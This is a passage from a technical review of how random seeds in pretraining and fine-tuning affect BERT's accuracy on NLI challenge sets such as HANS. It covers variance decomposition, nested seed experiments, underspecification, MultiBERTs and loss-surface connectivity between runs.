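The other two non-entailed categories would add a little variation. Together, the three categories would give the 100 runs an overall standard deviation of about 2.1 points if they varied independently, and 3 points if they were perfectly correlated. Both figures are still above 1.5, but a standard deviation from ten runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so chance could account for some of the difference.

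The training data may also account for some of it. The category means of the 100 runs imply an overall HANS score of about 57%, compared with 62% for the BERT-base runs of Zhou and colleagues. That gap is too large to be chance, so adding SNLI to the training data, or some other difference in training, seems to have changed how the models handle HANS.

The same arithmetic applies to the other models. RoBERTa-large has a standard deviation of 0.99 points on HANS. If all of that variation came from one category, scores on that category would have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

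### Fluctuation within a single run

Zhou and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of each pretrained model every 500 updates, or 117 per run, and tested BERT at each one. Its accuracy followed a smooth curve on MNLI and SNLI but fluctuated throughout training on HANS and the numerical stress test. On the numerical test, two neighbouring checkpoints from the same run could score very differently.

Some of the difference between finished runs may therefore come from when training happened to stop. If a run's score is swinging by several points, stopping 500 updates earlier could change the result about as much as a new seed would.

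*Signal and Noise* (2025) compares benchmarks for language models and finds that those whose scores fluctuate most over the last checkpoints of one run also tend to vary most between runs with different initial weights (R² = 0.82) or a different data order (R² = 0.86). Researchers who can do only one run could therefore use its last checkpoints to estimate roughly how noisy a test is. However, the comparison included general benchmarks such as HellaSwag, and the relationship may be different for sets like HANS.

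Some developers drop noisy tests. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a paper on a small Hindi language model, describes keeping only the benchmarks whose scores rise steadily during training. This makes sense for tracking progress, but in NLI it could remove the tests that reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts.

### Correlations between tests during training

Researchers usually pick the checkpoint with the best score on a standard validation set and then run the challenge sets on it. This works only if checkpoints that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. Zhou and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the checkpoints in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They calculated it for each run and averaged over the seeds S:

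Corr(A, B) = (1/|S|) Σ_s Spearman(scores on A during run s, scores on B during run s)

The correlations among the three standard tests were above 0.95. Most other pairs had low correlations, especially when one was the word overlap or numerical subset and the other was MNLI or SNLI. The best checkpoint on MNLI could therefore be average or poor on the numerical subset.

These correlations compare scores at different points within a run, so the standard tests probably correlate partly because all three scores rise during training. The correlations don't directly measure whether the seeds that finish highest on MNLI also finish highest on HANS.

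### Choosing checkpoints on the challenge sets themselves

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a poor choice of checkpoint caused the instability by checking whether a better choice reduced it in BERT-base. They split each challenge set and chose the checkpoint that scored highest on 80% of its examples, which an ordinary user could not do. They then compared its accuracy on the remaining 20% with that of the checkpoint that had the best MNLI score.

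| Test set | Mean: chosen on MNLI → on the challenge set | Standard deviation: chosen on MNLI → on the challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | 61.6 → 64.3 | 1.57 → 1.51 |
| Stress: numerical reasoning | 41.1 → 48.2 | 3.49 → 2.64 |
| Stress: word overlap | 59.9 → 66.0 | 0.88 → 2.70 |
| Stress: antonymy | 62.9 → 67.2 | 1.60 → 1.83 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9 → 81.0 | 0.33 → 0.52 |

Average accuracy rose on eleven of the twelve challenge sets, so better checkpoints existed than the ones chosen by MNLI score. The standard deviation fell on five sets and rose on seven. It hardly changed on HANS and tripled on the word overlap subset. The drop on the numerical test is small enough to be due to chance with only ten runs.

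The split made the task about as easy as it could be, because the 80% and the 20% came from the same source and, in HANS, from the same templates. Even so, HANS accuracy varied about as much between runs as before. Unlucky stopping points can't fully explain this variation, since it persisted when each run was represented by a checkpoint chosen for that test.

Choosing among seeds by their validation scores may not help much either. In the MRPC experiment, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* found that the 15% of BERT-base runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set, even though both sets came from the same source. Zhou, Savova and Wang compared five seeds across a range of language tasks and found that none was consistently best. One of the five was 42, which some practitioners believe works better than others.

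## Why template-built test sets amplify differences between runs

BERT-base's accuracy varies more between runs on HANS than on MNLI because its answers to different HANS examples tend to change together. Zhou and colleagues showed this by splitting the variance of a test score into two parts.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run answers example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. On a test with N examples, the run's accuracy is the average of these values:

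Acc = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ

Across seeds, each Cᵢ has a variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Each pair of examples also has a covariance, Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ). It is positive if the runs that get example i right also tend to get example j right, and negative if they tend to get j wrong. If the two answers vary independently, it is zero. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances of all its terms with one another, including each term with itself, so

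Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The covariance of a value with itself is its variance, and every other pair appears twice, once in each order. Separating the two kinds of term gives

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The Var(Cᵢ) terms make up the independent variance, the part that would remain if every answer varied independently. If a fraction pᵢ of runs get example i right, Var(Cᵢ) is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/4. Adding N such values and dividing by N² gives at most 1/(4N), so the independent variance shrinks towards zero as the test set grows.

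The covariance term does not necessarily shrink as examples are added. It covers N(N − 1)/2 pairs of examples, so it equals (1 − 1/N) times the average covariance between two different examples. Adding more examples of the same kind does not change that average.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and half of all runs get each one right. If a run's answers are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the score is 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 questions it falls to 0.5. If each run instead gets every question right or every question wrong, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points however many questions there are.

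### The measured parts

Zhou and colleagues estimated both parts from their ten BERT-base runs. The table gives square roots, in percentage points, so the squares of the last two columns add up to the square of the total, apart from rounding.

| Test set | Total | Independent | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress: numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
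| Stress: word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Stress: negation | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Stress: length mismatch | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Covariance makes up over 99% of the variance on HANS and about 44% on MNLI. The MNLI figure may be too high, because with ten runs, independent answers would produce a total as large as 0.24 about one time in fifteen. On SNLI, the total (0.11) was slightly below the independent part (0.13), so the estimated covariance was negative.

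Multiplying the independent variance by N gives the average variance of a single answer, which is about 0.03 on both HANS and MNLI. A typical HANS answer is therefore no more sensitive to the seed than a typical MNLI answer. The HANS score is less stable because changes in its answers mostly add up, whereas those on MNLI mostly cancel out. Single answers on the numerical test are less stable, with an average variance of about 0.08, but the score would vary by only a third of a point if the answers did not covary.

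### How a weak correlation produces a 12-point spread

The 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen allow a similar calculation for the most variable part of HANS, the non-entailed lexical overlap examples. There are 5,000 of them, with a mean accuracy of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If the answers varied independently, the spread would be widest when every example had the same 28% chance of a correct answer. Its standard deviation would then be

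√(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0063, or about 0.6 points.

The actual variance, 0.12² = 0.0144, is more than 350 times this maximum. Nearly all of it must come from covariance between examples, so the average covariance between two examples is also about 0.0144. The average variance of a single answer is at most 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20, so the average correlation is at least 0.0144 / 0.20 ≈ 0.07.

A correlation of only 0.07 between two examples makes the score on 5,000 examples as variable as a score on 14 independent ones (0.20 / 0.0144), because the category contains about 12.5 million pairs.

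The calculation treats the test set as fixed and the 100 seeds as independent draws. The examples need not be equally difficult, since unequal difficulty would only raise the minimum. The average gives more weight to pairs whose answers vary more, so examples that every run gets wrong hardly count. Sampling error in the standard deviation puts the minimum between roughly 0.06 and 0.08. Within a single template, the correlation can be much higher. For swapped subjects and objects, accuracy has a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, so the correlation is at least 0.17² / (0.19 × 0.81) ≈ 0.19.

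A small difference between runs can flip many correlated answers because accuracy counts only the most probable label. Suppose one run gives "entailment" a probability of 51% to 55% on every example of a non-entailed template, and another run gives it 6 percentage points less. If the remaining probability goes to "contradiction", the first run scores 0% and the second scores 100%. On MNLI, the probabilities are likely to be more spread out, so the same shift would change fewer labels, and some of those changes would turn right answers into wrong ones.

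### The most correlated pair

Zhou and colleagues found the largest covariance, 0.278, between two HANS items. In one, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer." In the other, "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager."

The true covariance of two right-or-wrong answers cannot exceed 0.25, so 0.278 looks like a sample covariance, which is computed by dividing by one less than the number of runs. With ten runs, the sample covariance can reach at most 10 × 0.25 / 9 ≈ 0.278, when five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. The most correlated pair in the reading comprehension data has the same covariance, which also suggests that 0.278 is the maximum.

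Some pairs would reach this ceiling by chance. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, so if five runs get each of two unrelated examples right, the chance that they are the same five is 1 in 252. If 1,000 of the 30,000 HANS examples had an even split, chance alone would produce nearly 2,000 perfect matches. The pair is therefore weak evidence that similar sentences cause the covariance. However, its two correct labels are opposite, so the match can't be explained by some runs answering "entailment" more often, which would have made one answer right and the other wrong.

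### Noise from a finite test and real differences between runs

A score can differ between two runs because one is better at the task, or because the test happens to contain more of the examples that it gets right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates these by treating the test set as a random sample from a larger source. A run's true accuracy is its accuracy on the whole source. Jordan proves that the variance of true accuracy across runs equals the average covariance between two examples drawn at random from the source. For an average test set of N examples,

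Var(test accuracy) = (1 − 1/N) · Var(true accuracy) + (1/N) · average Var(Cᵢ)

This is the split Zhou and colleagues made, with an interpretation for each part. The independent variance is noise from the test set's finite size, and the covariance term, multiplied by N/(N − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much the runs really differ.

Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 that independent errors alone would have produced. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033. Jordan also split the test set in half and found that the best quarter of runs on one half were 0.02 points above average on the other, so their high scores were almost entirely luck.

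The measurements by Zhou and colleagues imply that if HANS were split into random halves, the correlation across runs between the two scores should be about 0.99, compared with about 0.3 for MNLI. A BERT run that does well on HANS would do well again on 30,000 new examples from the same program, so a small test sample does not explain the differences between runs. However, the program builds its sentences from thirty templates and a word list, so the result applies to sentences of those kinds and not to English in general.

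Real differences between runs can also appear on an ordinary test. For the paraphrase task MRPC, Jordan estimates that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large, and attributes the larger figure to unstable fine-tuning. High covariance alone therefore doesn't show that a test is repetitive.

### Repetitive templates or different rules

One interpretation is that HANS exaggerates trivial differences between runs because its thousands of examples are variations on a few questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the covariance between examples largely to similar grammar and vocabulary. When they plotted the correlations between examples during training, HANS showed distinct blocks that matched its templates, while correlations on MNLI were uniformly low. They also point out that the most unstable test sets are mostly generated by programs, and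 that those made from natural text are steadier. On the natural EQUATE set, for instance, the independent part of the variation (0.59 points) exceeded the covariance part (0.31).

Repetition cannot fully explain the variance, because scores on some repetitive tests are stable. The length mismatch subset adds "and true is true" to each MNLI pair five times and the word overlap subset adds it only once, but scores on length mismatch are much steadier. Within HANS, accuracy on the 1,000 passive examples barely changes between seeds, even though the examples share a template. For accuracy to vary widely between seeds, the examples must share a feature that different runs handle differently, and nearly identical wording is only one way they can share such a feature.

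Examples from different templates also covary. In the non-entailed lexical overlap category, where accuracy on the subcases tends to rise and fall together, about 70% of the variance comes from pairs of examples in different templates. The templates differ in grammar, but their hypotheses all reuse the premise's words. Adding more templates of this type would do little to steady the score, but adding examples that test unrelated skills could help.

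This pattern suggests that runs differ in how much they rely on word overlap. A general reluctance to answer "entailment" doesn't explain it well, because every run got at least 93% of the entailed lexical overlap examples right. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes the more successful of the 100 runs as using syntactic features and the others as using a strategy close to ignoring word order. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether the runs use two distinct rules or the same rule to different degrees. A low-scoring run might give non-entailed examples a slightly lower probability of entailment than entailed ones, but not low enough to change its answer.

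The size of the difference in scores between runs depends on the test set. MNLI's matched development set would contain six or seven pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic if they occurred at the rate McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in the training set. If a run's accuracy on those pairs rose from 5% to 55%, it would gain about three correct answers, or 0.03 percentage points of overall accuracy. The same improvement on the corresponding HANS category would add 2,500 correct answers. A 50-point gap on HANS is therefore a poor guide to how often two runs would disagree on ordinary text.

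Real differences between runs can appear without templates, as they do in image classifiers. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on several tests. It was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set, 0.071 on a newer set meant to match it, and between 0.18 and 0.26 on three sets that differ from the training photos. These spreads are far smaller than those on HANS. Accuracy on the two sets with many sketch-like images was modestly correlated (R² = 0.14), but runs that did better on sketches did no better on ObjectNet, the third set. The runs seem to differ in how they handle particular features rather than in general robustness.

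### What the decomposition leaves unexplained

The variance formula holds for any collection of right and wrong answers. It describes how differences between runs add up to a large spread in scores, but not why the runs differ. Jordan calls the reason for greater variance on shifted tests unknown, but notes that the image results fit a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They studied logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, and found that its behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data depended more on the initial weights when it was not pretrained. MNLI similarly provides little information about sentences that contradict the overlap heuristic. But all the BERT runs shared their pretrained weights, so the theory doesn't apply directly.

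The particular random numbers may matter less than how sensitive training is to any change. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Jordan multiplied one initial weight by 1.001 and kept the seed the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In shorter training, changing the weight caused less disagreement than changing the seed. BERT's fine-tuning lasts only three epochs and starts from pretrained weights, so its starting point could matter more than it did in the long image runs.

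## Separating pretraining randomness from fine-tuning randomness

The 100 BERT runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen all started from the same pretrained weights, so the spread in their HANS scores comes entirely from fine-tuning. To measure how much pretraining randomness adds, researchers have to repeat the pretraining too, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

### The nested design

In a nested design, researchers pretrain several models that differ only in their pretraining seed, then fine-tune each one several times. Two runs from the same checkpoint differ only in fine-tuning randomness, while two runs from different checkpoints differ in both kinds. The score of run j from checkpoint i is then

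Yᵢⱼ = μ + Pᵢ + Fᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, Pᵢ is the effect of the checkpoint and Fᵢⱼ is the effect of that particular fine-tuning run. The total variance is σ_P² + σ_F², one part for each stage.

The spread among runs from the same checkpoint gives an estimate of σ_F². The spread among checkpoint averages overstates σ_P², because an average of n runs still contains some fine-tuning noise, with variance σ_F²/n. If fine-tuning alone has a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, averages of five runs will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points even when every checkpoint is equally good. The F statistic allows for this:

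F = n × (variance of checkpoint averages) / (average variance within checkpoints)

F is close to 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. The pretraining seed's share of the total variance is approximately (F − 1)/(F + n − 1).

The number of checkpoints limits the precision of the σ_P estimate, and additional fine-tuning runs can't make up for having too few. With five checkpoints, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 35% of its value, and with 25 it is about 14%.

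### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied this design to NLI in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They pretrained the 340-million-parameter BERT-large five times on the same text and fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI 20 times. The 100 runs scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched MNLI set and between 83.8% and 84.7% on the mismatched one. Scores varied much more on most of the challenge sets.

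The table gives their F statistics, the shares computed from the formula above with n = 20, and the rank correlation between each test and matched MNLI accuracy across the 100 runs. The stress tests here are the versions built from matched MNLI pairs, except for numerical reasoning, which has only one version.

| Test | F | Share from pretraining seed | Rank correlation with matched MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
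| MNLI matched | 1.71 | 3% | – |
| MNLI mismatched | 20.18 | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Stress: length mismatch | 4.83 | 16% | 0.33 |
| Stress: word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Stress: numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Stress: antonymy | 15.46 | 42% | 0.05 |
| Stress: negation | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
| Stress: spelling | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |

A seed can account for a large share of the variance even when the scores vary little. The pretraining seed accounts for about half of the variance on the mismatched MNLI set, where all 100 scores lie within 0.9 points of one another.

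On HANS, most of the variance comes from fine-tuning, but the estimate of 16% for pretraining's share is rough. If both effects are normally distributed, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 67%, so the apparent differences between HANS and most of the stress tests could be due to chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation they saw. These results support that conjecture, but the increase may be modest. If pretraining also accounted for 16% of the variance for BERT-base on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples, varying both seeds would raise the standard deviation from 12 points to about 13 (12/√0.84). If pretraining's share were at the top of its confidence interval, the standard deviation would rise to about 21 points.

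Zhou and colleagues left open whether the runs that score highest on MNLI also score highest on the challenge sets, and the rank correlations help answer this. On HANS, the correlation is 0.07, with a confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.27, so picking the best run by MNLI accuracy would hardly help. It would help a little on the spelling subset, whose pairs are ordinary MNLI examples with misspellings.

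The runs also did not differ in some general robustness that would show up on every challenge set. HANS accuracy had a rank correlation of at most 0.2 with accuracy on any stress-test subset. Accuracies on the negation and word overlap subsets were more closely correlated with each other, at 0.4 to 0.5, probably because both subsets add an irrelevant true statement to the hypothesis.

### Underspecification

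D'Amour and colleagues treat these results as a case of underspecification. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution P and returns a model f with a low expected loss on new data from P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y is its correct label and ℓ is the loss on that example. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same R_P(f). This is harmless as long as new data also come from P. On data from other distributions, the models may behave differently from one another, and a pipeline that selects only for low R_P has no way to select the ones that behave well.

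They contrast this with structural failure, where a shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution. One of their examples is a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they found suspicious. The ink may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model for such photographs has to use it. Every well-trained run should then have the same defect, whereas underspecification leads to runs with different defects.

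The lexical overlap heuristic fits the second description better. A model that followed English grammar could correctly label both the MNLI pairs that support the heuristic and those that contradict it, so nothing in the data makes the shortcut better than the correct rule.

BERT's failure on passives is harder to classify. Here too, the correct rule would not reduce MNLI accuracy, but all 100 runs in McCoy, Min and Linzen got nearly every passive example wrong. Even when the training data is compatible with several rules, the architecture, the pretrained weights or the optimiser can consistently push runs towards one of them. Uniform failure is therefore weak evidence that a task is structurally flawed. The runs also started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so a different pretraining seed might change the result.

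D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in social stereotypes. They fine-tuned the same five checkpoints to rate how similar two sentences are, then had each model rate "a doctor is walking" against "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and likewise for other professions. For each run, they correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although every run scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. On a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, with accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The F statistics imply that the pretraining seed contributed 30% of the variance in these correlations on the first task and 26% on the second.

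Some of these differences exist before fine-tuning. StereoSet tests whether a pretrained model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence, and the five checkpoints' overall scores on it spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, design and training data.

### MultiBERTs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), a group at Google that included D'Amour and Linzen, released a larger set of checkpoints with *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They wanted other researchers to be able to separate the properties of one particular trained model from those of the procedure that produced it, and they also released a statistical method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap.

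They fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on MNLI and measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same example.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 3.5 |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% | 4.1 |
| HANS, non-entailed examples | 88.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 |

The MNLI figure for runs with the same pretraining seed is close to the 93.1% that McCoy, Min and Linzen measured on theirs.

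Changing the pretraining seed increases disagreement between runs by about the same proportion in all three rows. Disagreement rises from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the non-entailed HANS examples, an increase of about 55% in both cases. Sellam and colleagues conclude that the pretraining seed matters much more on challenge sets, which is true in percentage points because runs disagree more on HANS to begin with.

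These figures also split the variance of individual answers by source. If a fraction p of runs get an example right, two independent runs differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of that answer. The ratio of the two disagreement rates is therefore the fraction of the variance that remains when the checkpoint is fixed. For the non-entailed HANS examples this is 11.7/18.1, or 65%, so the pretraining seed accounts for the other 35%. The same calculation puts the pretraining seed's share at 34% for HANS as a whole and, extended to three labels, at 35% for MNLI, so by this measure its share is about the same on HANS as on MNLI.

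The split between pretraining and fine-tuning randomness could be different for accuracy than for agreement. Agreement depends on single answers, while nearly all the variance in HANS accuracy comes from answers that change together. Two runs can disagree on 18% of the examples and still have the same accuracy if each is right on half of the examples they disagree on.

Sellam and colleagues also plot the distribution of accuracy on the non-entailed examples across the five runs for each pretraining seed. They report that accuracy varies over a range of nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the range is for checkpoint averages or single runs. The category figures of McCoy, Min and Linzen imply that fine-tuning alone gives a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points on the non-entailed half. With that much noise, 25 averages of five runs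 would typically span 8 to 11 points if the checkpoints did not differ, so a range of 20 would indicate a real difference between them. But 125 single runs would typically span more than 20 points from fine-tuning noise alone.

The clearest effect of the pretraining seed in the MultiBERTs experiments is on gender stereotypes in pronoun resolution. The correlation with employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 between checkpoints. When Sellam and colleagues averaged the five runs from each checkpoint, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of five runs drawn at random from all checkpoints. These figures would be about equal if the checkpoint made no difference, so most of the variance must come from pretraining.

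This share is much larger than the 26% implied by D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun experiment, which used the same sentence templates. A likely reason is that Sellam and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained only a small classifier on top, so fine-tuning could not change the pretrained representations and had fewer ways to add variation.

Five runs per checkpoint can also exaggerate the differences between checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new classifiers on each of five checkpoints and found that four of the checkpoints were closer together than they had first appeared, while the fifth remained clearly different.

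### Initial weights and data order

Dodge and colleagues separated the two effects of the fine-tuning seed by crossing many classifier initialisations with many data orders, for a total of 2,100 BERT runs on four tasks. Initialisation and data order contributed about equally to the variance, and some initialisations did well on all four tasks. MNLI was not one of the four, and the scores came from ordinary validation sets, so the result doesn't establish whether initialisation or data order matters more on HANS. An initialisation that is good for in-distribution accuracy might be only average for avoiding shortcuts.

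In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) did a similar experiment on pretraining. They took ten small networks, paired each network's initial weights with every other network's data order, and pretrained and fine-tuned the 90 new combinations. A network's original score on an out-of-distribution test was almost unrelated to how well its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best original network scored about 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with other data orders. Good results seem to depend on the combination, so nobody could reuse a "lucky" initialisation on its own. Each combination had only one pretraining run, so some of the apparent interaction could be noise.

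### Later work on generative models

The ten networks came from a larger experiment in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer networks on statements about the cities, such as how far apart two of them are, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, but the test mixed the two groups.

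The final pretraining losses of the 278 networks were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of 43 randomly chosen networks with ten seeds, and the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance. In a second experiment, with seven networks and 14 fine-tuning seeds each, its share was 90%, but this figure is inflated because they picked the seven to include very good and very bad networks.

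They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models trained to predict the next word, which has ten public pretraining runs at each of several sizes. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked which country each of 160 people lives in, a question the model had never seen about those people. Answering it takes two steps, or "hops", and guessing would score 5%. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter model, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

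Each of these Pythia models was fine-tuned only once, all with the same seed, so the ranges don't show how much variation comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Yang and Park later fine-tuned three of the 20 models with four seeds each, which provides a partial check. The average scores for the three models were 0.222, 0.278 and 0.370, all within about 0.02 of the original single-run scores. This suggests that fine-tuning noise is small compared with the ranges, at least for models that score low.

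Another of their experiments tests whether the pretrained representations, meaning the network's internal activations, cause the difference. They trained two poor networks from the city experiment to reproduce a good network's activations at one layer, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good network's outputs instead did not help. Matching activations also raised the weakest 160-million-parameter Pythia model from 0.222 to 0.403, compared with 0.256 when the target was the model's own original activations. Two pretrained models can therefore make similar predictions and still differ internally in ways that affect what they learn later.

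### Where the studies agree and where they can't be compared

In every nested experiment here, the pretraining seed affects how fine-tuned models behave outside the training distribution, and in-distribution performance is a poor guide to the effect. The estimated share of variance due to the pretraining seed runs from 16% for HANS accuracy to 74% for the angle task, but these numbers measure different things, so the 74% does not apply to HANS. MNLI has almost 400,000 training pairs, and fine-tuning on it changes all of BERT's weights. The angle task depends on whether a network formed a map of the cities during pretraining, and fine-tuning rarely repaired a poor map.

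The effect of model size is also unclear. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five pretraining seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, without fine-tuning. They measured how far apart two models' next-word probabilities p and p′ are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

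KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / p′(s) )

The sum runs over every possible next word or word fragment s. Models with different seeds became more alike until about step 256 of training, while they were learning how common each word is. They moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. The models ended up most alike on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They were further apart on rare words than before training.

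In Yang and Park's experiment, the range of two-hop accuracy was about twice as wide at 410 million parameters as at 160 million, in models from the same family. This is compatible with the finding of Fehlauer and colleagues, which might suggest that larger models vary less after fine-tuning. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, where differences on rare constructions have little effect on the average, as they do on MNLI accuracy. The two-hop range also comes from only ten models per size, and the smaller models' scores were all low, which left less room for variation.

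*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* studies two much larger models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. It measures 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. The bias patterns grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, and the fine-tuning seed had a small effect.

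This agrees with the other studies that fine-tuning does not erase the effects of pretraining, but it is not evidence about pretraining randomness. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training text as well as pretraining seed, so the study can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of the other differences. The main experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and may have limited how much fine-tuning could change the models. The study also checked fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and again found that pretraining mattered more than the instruction data.

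## Comparing the weights and internal representations of different runs

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that their 100 BERT runs had settled in separate basins of the loss surface, but accuracy scores alone couldn't rule out a single wide basin. The weights of all 100 models are public. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used them in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* to look for regions of higher loss between the runs, and other researchers compared the same models layer by layer.

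### Loss along a straight line

To find out whether two runs share a valley, researchers can move in a straight line from one run's weights to the other's and measure the loss along the way. This is called interpolation. If the two runs have weights θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two runs' values. The averaged network may perform badly even if both runs perform well, because the effect of each weight depends on the others.

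The barrier height is the most that the loss L rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − α L(θ_A) − (1 − α) L(θ_B) ]

This can miss a ridge if both runs stopped partway up the sides of their valleys. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ_β, θ_γ)

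The following losses are invented to show the difference.

| Pair | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One valley | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two valleys, runs on the outer slopes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Two valleys, runs at the bottom | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

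In the second row, the midpoint is no higher than the ends, so the barrier height is zero. But the stretch from 0.25 to 0.75 starts and ends at 0.40 and reaches 0.50 in between, which gives a convexity gap of 0.10.

A basin is a region where such gaps stay below a small tolerance ε. The formal definition covers averages of any number of points w₁ to w_k in the region, with coefficients that are not negative and sum to 1:

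L(Σ αₖ wₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖ L(wₖ)

Checking only pairs of models is a weaker test than checking the whole triangle between three models in weight space, because the loss can stay low along every edge and still rise in the middle. Juneja and colleagues found small rises of this kind even among similar runs.

### Two clusters of runs

Juneja and colleagues first took the five runs with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples and the five with the lowest. They measured the MNLI loss at steps of 0.1 along the line between each pair of runs, using 512 validation examples. The loss usually rose to a ridge between a high-scoring and a low-scoring run, but there was usually no ridge between two runs from the same group. The ridge therefore appears on ordinary MNLI examples, without any data from HANS.

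They then calculated the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 runs and applied spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise distances. This produced two clusters, of 88 and 12 runs. The table gives each cluster's mean accuracy and standard deviation in percentage points.

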